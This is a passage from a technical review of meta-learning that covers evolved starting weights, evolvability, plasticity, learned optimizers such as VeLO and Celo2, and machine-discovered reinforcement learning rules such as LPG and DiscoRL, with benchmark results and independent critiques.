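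The outer gradient descent has to trace its calculation back through every inner step, which becomes impractical when there are many steps. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2018) replaces outer gradient descent with evolution. Each genome holds a network's starting weights and sometimes settings such as its learning rate. The network trains separately on several tasks, and its performance determines the genome's fitness. Offspring inherit mutated copies of the starting weights, but nothing the parent learned.

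On one test, networks with two layers of 40 neurons had to fit a sine wave from ten points in five gradient steps. Evolution did about as well as MAML, though its genetic algorithm maintained a population of 100 networks. Before any learning, the evolved network produced a sine wave, which the five steps adjusted to the new points.

Fernando and colleagues also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged cheetah, and compared this approach with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit the learned weights. When the cheetah had to run alternately forward and backward, the Lamarckian networks always ran backward, while the others learned to run in whichever direction each trial required. This result rests on only five evolutionary runs. When the target speed instead rose slightly with each trial, Lamarckian evolution did better, because the weights from one trial were a good starting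 point for the next.

In the running-direction task, the evolved learning rates rose because no fixed behavior could succeed in both directions. Learning didn't give way to instinct as it does in Baldwin's account. Evolution fixed what the tasks had in common, and the networks learned what differed.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) used nearly the same procedure on one task at a time. In one task, a small network learned facts, such as that canaries can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved starting weights cut the training needed to reach a set accuracy from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. Before training, the evolved networks were no better than networks at the start of evolution and sometimes worse, much like MAML's start in the one-weight example. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving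 cart, the evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 time steps out of 1,000, no better than an untrained one.

The journal *eLife* published the preprint with reviews that called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer considered the algorithm a rediscovery of earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues. Another asked for a control without selection, in which a network trains a little, receives random noise and trains again. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes each, evolution used some 40 million passes to shorten each training run by about 1,450, so it would reduce the total number of passes only after nearly 28,000 runs on the same task.

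### Evolvability as the thing to optimize

In all these experiments, the inner loop is learning within a lifetime, but it can also be further evolution. Evolvability ES, which Alexander Gajewski, Jeff Clune, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman published in 2019, searches for a network whose random mutants behave as differently from one another as possible. For a simulated walking robot, that could mean a network whose mutants walk in many directions, so that selection can quickly pick out the direction a new task requires. The algorithm performed competitively with MAML on simulated walking tasks, using networks with tens of thousands of weights. It rewards variety, useful or not, which fits Kirschner and Gerhart's definition of evolvability better than Wagner and Altenberg's.

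Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, prefer a definition of evolvability based on adaptation: how fit a genome's descendants are after some number of generations. If one round of mutation and selection counts as a learning step, this is the meta-learning objective. They argue that a large population in changing conditions optimizes this objective without a separate outer loop, provided that less fit lineages survive long enough to benefit from their better mutations.

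Their simplest test used genomes of two numbers. The first was the genome's fitness, and the second set how much its offspring's fitness varied, without affecting the genome's own fitness. When many lineages survived each generation, the second number rose steadily and fitness climbed ever faster. When only the single fittest genome survived, the second number showed no trend. The first result is acceleration in the full sense, but the setup puts no limit on it, because fitness has no ceiling and a large mutation is always as likely to help as to harm. In the long-term *E. coli* experiment, by contrast, useful mutations brought diminishing returns. The test's genomes also reproduced asexually, so gene shuffling could not interfere.

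In a second test, fitness was above zero only inside evenly spaced squares on a grid, and the squares' values changed every ten generations. Genomes evolved to place many of their offspring one square away, at a distance of 9 to 10 units. When the values never changed, genomes evolved to mutate as little as possible.

Results were mixed on the most realistic problem, moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. After 50 generations on a new target, populations that had already evolved with changing targets averaged −2.97, compared with −9.98 for populations starting from scratch (scores closer to zero are better). But the best individual from the populations starting from scratch scored −2.24, better than the top score of −2.96 in the populations that had evolved with changing targets. Frans and Witkowski suspect that genomes in the latter populations had suppressed mutation in a part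 of the network that still needed to improve.

### Connections that change during a lifetime

Brains learn partly through plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change with use. In Hebbian plasticity, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Researchers have evolved local rules like this since the 1990s, mostly for very small networks. *Finding online neural update rules by learning to remember* (Gregor, 2020) describes one such system, in which seven neurons with evolved rules solved a T-shaped maze. Gregor explains that larger cases are difficult because each candidate must be run for a whole lifetime to be scored, so harder problems with longer lifetimes leave time for fewer generations.

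In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) combined evolution and plasticity with a third loop. The network had 70 fully connected neurons. In each trial it received two signals, one after the other, each on or off, and then had to output yes or no. One task was to indicate whether both signals were on, and another was to repeat the first signal. There are 16 possible tasks of this form.

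The fastest loop is a single trial, in which the network has to hold the first signal in its activity until the second arrives. The middle loop is a lifetime of 400 trials on one task, during which connections change. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$w_{ij} + \pi_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is its strength at birth, $p_{ij}$ is a learned part that starts at zero, and $\pi_{ij}$ sets how much the learned part counts. Small random disturbances make neurons try slightly different activity, and after each answer a Hebbian rule uses the size of the error to adjust $p_{ij}$. The slowest loop, evolution, sets every $w_{ij}$ and $\pi_{ij}$, nearly 10,000 numbers in all. Miconi chose the form of the plasticity rule by hand.

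Miconi evolved the networks on 14 of the tasks and withheld the task of reporting whether the two signals were the same, along with its mirror image. Before evolution, networks learned almost nothing about the withheld task over a lifetime. After 1,000 generations, they learned it from the feedback on their answers. When Miconi repeated the experiment without plasticity, using an easier withheld task, the networks failed to learn even the tasks they had evolved on.

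A network of this size therefore needed all three loops, although the experiment did not test whether adding loops makes improvement accelerate. The unseen task came from a closed family of 16 tasks, and each network learned a single task per lifetime. With 1,000 networks per generation, evolution took roughly 400 million trials to produce a network that could learn such a task in 400 trials.

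## Learned optimizers

Chalmers let evolution set the coefficients of a formula for changing a network's weights. A learned optimizer goes further by making the whole update rule a trained neural network. It replaces hand-designed rules such as Adam, which researchers have long used to train large networks. A better optimizer would reduce the computation needed to train almost any AI system, including the next learned optimizer.

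### How a small network can replace Adam

Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient to change each weight. Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g$ is the current gradient for a weight $\theta$, then each step of Adam, leaving out some small corrections, is

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

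The average $m$ smooths out noise in recent gradients, and $v$ tracks their typical size. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the steps similar in size for weights with large gradients and weights with small ones. The user chooses the step size $\alpha$, also called the learning rate, and usually a schedule that raises it at the start of training and lowers it toward zero by the end.

A learned optimizer keeps running averages like these but lets a network decide how to combine them. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe a design from 2022 on which several later optimizers build. For each weight, the network takes 39 numbers as input. They include the weight's value, its current gradient, averages of the gradient over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and an average of the squared gradient. Others summarize the gradients in the same row and column of the layer, and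 11 numbers indicate how long training has been running. Two layers of four artificial neurons turn all this into a direction $d$ and a magnitude $c$, and the weight changes by

$$\Delta\theta = -0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\,c}$$

The network has fewer than 200 meta-parameters. It runs separately for every weight, so the same optimizer can train a network of any size.

The outer loop searches for good meta-parameters $\varphi$ by using the optimizer to train small networks on a range of tasks. Each stretch of training is called an unroll. The outer loop usually minimizes the average loss over all steps of the unroll, though some researchers use only the final loss.

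*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) gave the approach its modern form. Its optimizer was an LSTM, a neural network that carries memory from one step to the next, and it was trained by gradient descent through the sequence of updates it made. It outperformed hand-designed rules on the kinds of tasks it had trained on, which included minimizing simple mathematical functions, training small neural networks and restyling photographs as paintings.

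It also transferred to new tasks with a similar structure, but not much further. An optimizer meta-trained on a digit classifier with one layer of 20 neurons still worked when the classifier had 40 neurons or two layers. It failed when the researchers kept the images and goal the same but changed the formula that turns each neuron's input into its output. They replaced a smooth S-shaped curve with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

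### Why meta-training is difficult

Gradient descent through an unroll requires calculating how a tiny change in $\varphi$ alters the loss many steps later. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so differences can compound. If every step enlarged a difference by 5%, it would be 131 times as large after 100 steps and more than a billion trillion times as large after 1,000. The gradient then becomes enormous and erratic, and no longer shows which way to adjust the optimizer. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) found exploding gradients with long unrolls and strongly biased gradients with short ones.

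The bias arises because the best rule for a short run can be a poor one for a long run. Suppose one weight is already near its best value, but noise in the data disturbs it at every step. This noise adds 0.3 to the loss on average if steps are large and less than 0.02 if they are a tenth as large. A second weight is far from its best value and adds 1 to the loss at the start. Large steps close 1% of its remaining distance each time, small ones 0.1%, and its contribution to the loss is proportional to the square of that distance. After 10 steps, the total loss is about 1.12 with large steps and 0.99 with small ones. After 200 steps, it is 0.32 with large steps and 0.69 with small ones. An outer loop that stops at 10 steps therefore selects small steps, even though large steps give a lower loss after 200.

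In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analyzed a similar noisy problem and then tested real networks. Even with unrolls of 100 steps, a typical length at the time, the outer loop set learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

Evolution strategies avoid calculating a gradient through the unroll. The outer loop makes $n$ randomly altered copies of the optimizer, runs each one, and estimates the gradient from the results:

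$$\nabla_{\varphi} J \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\varphi+\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

$J$ is the loss over the unroll, $\epsilon_i$ is the random change to copy $i$, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of these changes. Changes that led to high losses get the most weight in the sum, so it points toward higher loss and the outer loop moves $\varphi$ the opposite way. Averaging over many nearby optimizers also smooths out the erratic behavior. This resembles mutation and selection, except that all the variants contribute to one update and none of them survives. The drawback is that each update to $\varphi$ takes $n$ complete training runs.

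Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to update $\varphi$ during a run. Their method cuts the unroll into segments of, say, 50 steps and keeps the partly trained networks from one segment to the next. Each copy of the optimizer receives a new random change at the start of each segment. By the third segment, its loss depends on all three changes, because the first two shaped the weights that the segment started from. Ordinary evolution strategies would attribute the loss to the third change alone and so reintroduce the short-term bias. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) attribute it to the sum of all the changes so far:

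$$\hat{g}_k = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_k^{(i)}\left(\epsilon_1^{(i)} + \epsilon_2^{(i)} + \dots + \epsilon_k^{(i)}\right)$$

where $L_k^{(i)}$ is copy $i$'s loss in segment $k$. Added up over the segments, these estimates are correct on average for the smoothed loss over the full unroll. A 2,000-step unroll then allows 40 updates instead of one.

### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) at Google tried to overcome poor transfer by scaling up meta-training. They meta-trained their optimizer, *VeLO*, for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Only compute savings across a great many later training runs could make up for the roughly 4,000 TPU-months this took.

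For each block of weights in the network being trained, VeLO gives an LSTM summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. The LSTM then generates the weights of a tiny network, which updates the individual weights in that block. The update rule can therefore differ between layers and change during training, while updating each weight still takes little computation.

The researchers trained VeLO on tasks that randomly combined types of network, datasets, loss functions and layer sizes. They used ordinary evolution strategies with full-length unrolls and scored only the final training loss. They built in no schedule, but with this training VeLO learned to take small steps at the start and to shrink its steps toward the end.

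Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster on all 83 small test tasks than Adam did with the best of 15 learning rates. On about half of them, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat a more flexible variant of Adam on over 85% of the tasks, even though that variant used the best of 1,000 settings for each task. These small tasks were similar to the ones used in meta-training. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger tasks from the benchmark organization MLCommons.

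VeLO's advantage disappeared for models above roughly 500 million parameters. It did worse than a well-tuned Adam on a 650-million-parameter image model. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though it processed four times as much text per step. Few of the meta-training tasks had involved models with even about 25 million parameters.

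Long runs caused a similar problem. VeLO's meta-training included no runs longer than 200,000 steps. When training a network to predict crystal properties, VeLO did far better than the tuned alternative in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but its runs of 200,000 steps or more ended with worse results than its shorter ones. VeLO also did poorly at reinforcement learning, which its meta-training had left out. In one of two tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned only to stand in place.

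Rezk and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons tasks. They disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must specify the number of training steps in advance and the result depends on that choice. Adam reached the training-loss targets much faster than VeLO, but VeLO had the best overall score for how quickly it reached targets on validation data, which the networks had not trained on.

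The first of these results seems to conflict with Metz and colleagues' own MLCommons tests because the two groups measured different things. Metz and colleagues compared losses after a set number of steps, while Rezk and colleagues measured the time to reach a target. VeLO's loss often falls sharply just before the planned end of training, because its outer loop optimized only the final loss. This late drop probably helps VeLO in Metz and colleagues' comparison and hurts it in Rezk and colleagues'.

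### Celo2

Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues published in February 2026, learns only the direction of each update. The user chooses the step size and its schedule, as with Adam. VeLO had to learn a full schedule of step sizes as well, and a schedule that suits small models may not suit large ones.

The update takes four steps:

1. The optimizer refreshes its running averages of the gradient.
2. A network with two layers of eight neurons turns these averages, the gradient and the weight's value into one number for each weight. It receives no information about how long training has lasted.
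3. For each block of weights, Celo2 divides these numbers by their root mean square, which is a measure of their typical size.
4. It multiplies the result by the user's step size and subtracts it from the weights.

Because of the division in the third step, the network controls only the relative sizes of the changes within a block. A network whose outputs are the right size for a tiny image classifier therefore can't cause steps that are far too large in a language model.

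Meta-training used four image classification tasks, including handwritten digits and house numbers, with the images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The unrolls lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, and the researchers used PES with 50-step segments. They multiplied the starting weights of each small network by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000 so that the optimizer would train on weights of very different sizes. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

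Moudgil and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time and training a 30-million-parameter language model. For these tests, they used a simpler version of Celo2 that follows only the four steps above.

| Version of the optimizer | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.812 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude | 3.900 |
| Output not divided by its typical size | 3.961 |
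| Four neurons per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| No random rescaling of starting weights | 4.417 |

The random rescaling made the largest difference. Like the noise in Kouvaris and colleagues' insect model, it varied the training cases to discourage overfitting, but here the variation was of a kind that the optimizer would meet in new networks.

The full version of Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in meta-training. Training remained stable and reached a lower loss than with VeLO or a tuned AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. On an image task that ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any unroll in meta-training, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. It roughly matched AdamW at learning to play Atari games, where VeLO stopped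 improving early.

These comparisons allowed Celo2 a search over step sizes, so they don't show how it does without tuning.

### How much of the gain is learned

The full Celo2 also includes parts that people designed. One is orthogonalization, which comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so do the proposed changes to them. A few patterns usually dominate the matrix of changes. Muon uses repeated matrix multiplications to give all the patterns about the same strength, which amplifies the rare ones. Muon does this to a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 does it to the output of its learned network. Celo2 also uses AdamW for some weights, including the tables that represent words in language models.

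Without these borrowed parts, Celo2 still trained a 124-million-parameter language model stably, but the loss was higher. Adding them after meta-training helped, and including them during meta-training helped more.

The clearest measure of what the learned part contributes is a comparison with Muon on the same model. Moudgil and colleagues set up one version of Celo2 to differ from Muon only in what it orthogonalized. Its final validation loss was 3.35588, compared with 3.35636 for Muon. The model trained with Celo2 therefore gave the correct next word or word fragment a probability about 0.05% higher on average, which is too small a difference to matter in practice. The standard version of Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.36785, but both versions had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run.

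Most of Celo2's lead over AdamW at this size seems to come from parts Muon already had. The learned network replaced Muon's simple running average without making the result worse, even though it was trained for only 4.5 hours on tiny images. But orthogonalization made each training step take about 1.3 times as long as with Adam in the researchers' tests, and Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam because it keeps extra running averages.

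### Longer training and help from an expert

PES removes the bias of short segments, but the unrolls are still much shorter than real training runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) noted in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that each unroll also starts from a new, untrained network. The outer loop therefore keeps using compute on the early steps long after the optimizer has learned to handle them.

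The ELO method saves the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before training stalls or goes wrong. It starts 80% of later unrolls from a saved state, so one unroll can continue another. When 90% of unrolls started from a saved state, some runs reached step 91,221, compared with step 5,153 when 10% did.

But an untrained optimizer makes bad updates, and their effects accumulate over such long runs. With frequent resuming alone, meta-training became unstable. ELO therefore begins by having a hand-designed "expert" optimizer train the small networks, while the outer loop scores the learned optimizer on how closely its updates match the expert's in direction and size. The learned optimizer gradually takes over the training, and its score shifts from imitation to the loss it achieves. Adam was the best expert for a simple optimizer without orthogonalization, and Muon was the best for Celo2.

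Meta-training took less than seven hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU and used the same four tasks with tiny images. Huang and colleagues then trained two full-sized image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on the ImageNet dataset.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
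| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

The simple optimizer gained the most, and on one of the two models it overtook AdamW without using any of Muon's components. The learned optimizers also needed more data augmentation (random changes to the training images), because they overfitted at the level that worked well for AdamW. The researchers tuned this level separately for each method. The image tests did not include Muon.

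On language models, Celo2 with ELO had a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss, although the ELO version still beat AdamW and the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones, and suspect that the small scale of meta-training is the cause. The outer loop also began by copying Muon, so the wins over Muon build on a human discovery.

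### Recombining past gradients

An optimizer from October 2026 gives the network much less to decide. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, store averages of past gradients over separate periods. The first slot holds the latest gradient, and the next ones hold averages over up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 earlier steps. The update for a group of up to 256 weights is

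$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_{h} \alpha_h S_h$$

where $S_h$ is the average gradient in slot $h$ and $\alpha_h$ is a positive number that the network chooses. The network thus decides how much to trust recent and older gradients, and cannot move a group of weights in a direction unrelated to them.

Meta-training the optimizer took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with at most 8,450 weights. It used gradient descent through only 20 steps at a time, which would normally risk short-horizon bias. The restricted form of the update may have limited this bias, since the optimizer remained stable in runs of 250,000 steps.

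The new optimizer beat Adam on most of the tests, but the main comparison used Adam with the same constant learning rate on every task. On a small image model, the new optimizer reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for this version of Adam. Adam with a learning rate chosen for the task reached 32.4%, a tuned AdamW 33.5% and VeLO 35.2%. The new optimizer compared better with tuned methods on nine small networks for graph data, where its average accuracy was 76.4%, slightly above the 76.2% of the best tuned classical method.

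On BERT-Tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, the new optimizer reached a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.64 for the tuned Adam, although Adam still handled some of the weights in this test. On BERT-Base, with 110 million parameters, the new optimizer and the fixed Adam tied at 7.41. This loss is much higher than BERT-Tiny's, which suggests that neither optimizer trained the larger model properly, so the tie is weak evidence that the method scales. The researchers did not compare the new optimizer with Muon.

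Celo2 did worse than the fixed Adam on average across the 12 main tasks in this study. Choi and colleagues used preset step sizes instead of tuning them for each task, and the result shows how much Celo2 depends on the user's choice of step size.

### Use in large training runs

Learned optimizers seem to have had little use outside research. Moudgil and colleagues report limited practical adoption, which they attribute to poor meta-generalization (performance on tasks unlike those of meta-training) and the cost of meta-training. They hope their approach will eventually be good enough for training foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Huang and colleagues also say that hand-designed optimizers dominate in practice. Neither group names a leading lab that trains its large models with a learned optimizer, though labs don't always disclose their methods.

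Muon spread faster. Within about a year of its introduction, the Chinese lab Moonshot had adapted it for large language models, and Moudgil and colleagues used Moonshot's version as their baseline. Muon needed no meta-training, and engineers already know how to tune its few settings.

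## Reinforcement learning rules discovered by machine

A learned optimizer works on a loss that its users have already defined. In reinforcement learning, defining a useful loss is much of the difficulty. An agent that wins a game after 500 moves may receive a single reward, with no sign of which moves led to it, and its learning rule has to turn that reward into better behavior. Researchers designed such rules by hand for decades, and more recently some have used an outer loop to find them.

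### What a rule has to specify

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rule for improving the policy must specify what the agent learns to predict and how predictions and rewards change the policy. Most rules have the agent predict value, the total reward it can expect from its current situation onward. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

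Suppose an agent values its position at 5. It acts, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a position that it values at 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, a better estimate for the first position is

$$r + \gamma\, v(s') = 1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$$

The action therefore turned out 1.4 better than expected, a difference known as its advantage. A2C, a standard hand-designed rule, would make the action more probable and move the value estimate from 5 toward 6.4. Correcting one prediction with a later one, called bootstrapping, lets the agent learn before the game ends. DQN, another standard rule, predicts the value of each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest value.

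Even the discount factor is a difficult choice. A low one often speeds up early learning but makes the agent shortsighted. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let an outer loop adjust it while the agent trained. If the rule's settings are $\eta$ and an update changes the agent's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then

$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

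where $J'$ measures the updated agent's performance on new experience. The last factor gives the effect of a small change in the settings on the updated agent, and the factor before it gives the effect of that difference on performance. The product is the meta-gradient, the direction in which to adjust the settings. MAML's outer loop uses the same kind of calculation to choose starting weights.

In one illustration, an agent passed through states that alternately gave a reliable reward of 0.1 and random rewards averaging zero. The outer loop learned a high discount factor for the reliable states and a low one for the noisy states. Adjusting the discount factor and a bootstrapping setting this way gave the best results at the time on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) went further and used a neural network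 to produce the entire target toward which the agent updates. These methods adapt a rule to one agent as it trains, so they do not produce a general rule for use elsewhere.

### Learned Policy Gradient

In the same year, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, looked for a complete rule that would work in new environments. With their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs its policy and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning, instead of a value prediction. Optimization in the outer loop determines how these numbers are used.

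The rule is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience backward, from last to first. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's 30 numbers before and after the action. It never receives the image on the screen or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents in very different games. Its outputs are a number $\hat{\pi}$ and a target list $\hat{y}$, and the agent's parameters change in the direction

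$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

The first term makes action $a$ more probable in situation $s$ when $\hat{\pi}$ is positive and less probable when it is negative. The second term moves the agent's list $y$ toward the target by reducing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far apart the two are.

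Meta-training was unstable because the predictions are useless until the rule can use them, and the rule can't use them until they carry information. Oh and colleagues had to penalize extreme outputs and choose separate learning rates for each environment.

Meta-training used 15 toy environments. Ten were small grids where agents collected objects, and five were chains of decisions in which the first choice determined a reward at the end. The training took about 10 billion steps of experience and 24 hours on 16 TPU cores.

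The outer loop found a way to use the agent's 30 numbers as a substitute for a value function. In grids that were not part of meta-training, a small network could recover the true values from these numbers almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate. It could also recover values for lower discount factors, which the conventional estimate did not contain. A version of LPG that used a hand-designed value function did much worse on the training environments.

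Agents trained with LPG beat human scores on 14 of 57 Atari games, which are far more complex than the toy environments. A2C was still better overall, though LPG beat it on a few games. The researchers had used two of the Atari games to select the final rule and its settings. Agents beat human scores on more games as the researchers added toy environments, and the chains with delayed rewards helped most.

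LPG also beat A2C on most of its training environments, even though the outer loop used A2C to calculate the meta-gradient. Oh and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle replace A2C there. A discovered rule could therefore be used to help find the next one, but they did not try this.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied the approach to complex environments with DiscoRL, published in *Nature*. A meta-network defines each agent's loss by setting targets for its policy and predictions. Some predictions have a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, while others do not.

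At first the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets are useless. A large population of agents trains in parallel, each in its own environment but with the same meta-network. The outer loop measures how well the agents perform after several updates, backpropagates through those updates to get the meta-gradient, and uses it to adjust the meta-network. New agents replace old ones after 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for untrained agents as well as experienced ones.

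The first version, Disco57, was meta-trained on the 57 Atari games. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, the best version of the rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total, which equals three of the longest agent lifetimes in each game. The second version, Disco103, added the games of ProcGen, which have randomly generated levels, and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. Meta-training it took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. This was about 320 times as many core-hours as LPG used, and the TPUs were a newer type.

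DeepMind tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30 without further meta-training. It also tested Disco57 and Disco103 on three benchmarks that neither had been meta-trained on: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. The baselines included PPO, a widely used hand-designed rule. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) reports that Disco103 surpassed PPO and achieved the best results on Atari and ProcGen, though it had been meta-trained on both.

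The rule performed better as the researchers increased the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and the total amount of experience. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those in meta-training. VeLO, by contrast, had failed on models much larger than the ones it was trained on. Some of the predictions without a preset meaning signaled that large rewards were coming soon, or how varied the agent's choices would soon become. Conventional value estimates do not separate out this information.

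### Tests of DiscoRL by others

DeepMind released Disco103, and several researchers tested it in 2026. Gaspard compared it with DQN on six tasks and also repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale. The scores below are averages over five agents, and higher is better.

| Task | DQN | Disco103 | Gaspard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
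| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

DQN, a much older rule, outperformed Disco103 in four of the six comparisons, but under conditions unlike those of Disco103's meta-training. The agents were small networks that trained for only 4 million steps, and in the Atari games they received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. The results therefore don't contradict DeepMind's, but they show that Disco103 is not always the better choice.

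Gaspard's own rule started from random weights and trained on 16 artificial environments built from random neural networks for 225 million steps, less than 1% of Disco57's total. New agents trained with it outscored agents trained with the initial random rule on all 26 games in the study, including the six above. The discovery procedure worked with relatively little training, at least in this one run, though agents using the resulting rule did worse than DQN on every human-designed task.

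Luo examined the memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. In Catch, a game of catching a falling ball, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, they learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to small rewards.

Another of Luo's tests reversed the effects of the agent's actions partway through training. After the switch, Disco103's average score was 0.52 higher than DQN's, on a scale where random play is 0 and perfect play is 1, but this advantage was due to how long each method kept old data. DQN learns from a store of past experience, much of which was misleading after the switch. When both methods had stores of the same size, DQN scored 0.09 higher.

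Disco103 was also no better than older rules at finding distant rewards. In a test that requires a long series of correct choices, it solved 12 of 15 runs at a length of 12, while A2C and DQN each solved 11. None of the three was reliable at greater lengths.

Disco103 learned from agents that acted alone, so teamwork is a further test of meta-generalization. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it to train pairs of agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a version of PPO for teams. The PPO agents had scored 18.49 with the partners they trained with, but relied on habits that made them collide with other partners. In a short navigation task, however, the agent Disco103 was training got slightly worse when paired with its partner's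 original, untrained version. Disco103's teams still improved by 1.07 points because the partner had learned to compensate.

None of these studies used Disco103 to train a large commercial system. Luo notes that language models trained by reinforcement learning use hand-designed objectives such as PPO and GRPO.

### Rules that people can read

DiscoRL's rule consists of network weights, so researchers can run it but can't easily see why it works or which parts matter. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) found a rule of this kind and then rewrote it as a formula.

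Lu and colleagues started from PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. Let $r$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ its advantage. PPO updates the policy to increase $rA$, but removes the incentive once $r$ has moved too far in the desired direction, usually below 0.8 or above 1.2. They replaced this cutoff with a learned penalty $f(r, A)$, so that the agent maximizes $rA - f$. They required the penalty to be nonnegative, and to be zero and flat at $r = 1$. Under these conditions, ideal updates provably never make the policy worse.

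The penalty was a network with a single layer of 128 neurons, initially close to PPO's penalty. Evolution strategies trained it for two days on four GPUs, using only a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The resulting rule, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), also beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots. A version that started from scratch did much worse, although its training used 350 TPUs for two days. It learned a cutoff like PPO's, but only for actions with negative advantage.

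Because the penalty depends on just two quantities, the researchers could plot it and look for patterns. Two features stood out, and they captured both in a formula:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - 2\tanh\big((r-1)A/2\big)\big) & A \ge 0\\[4pt] \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A\log r - 0.6\tanh\big(A\log r/0.6\big)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

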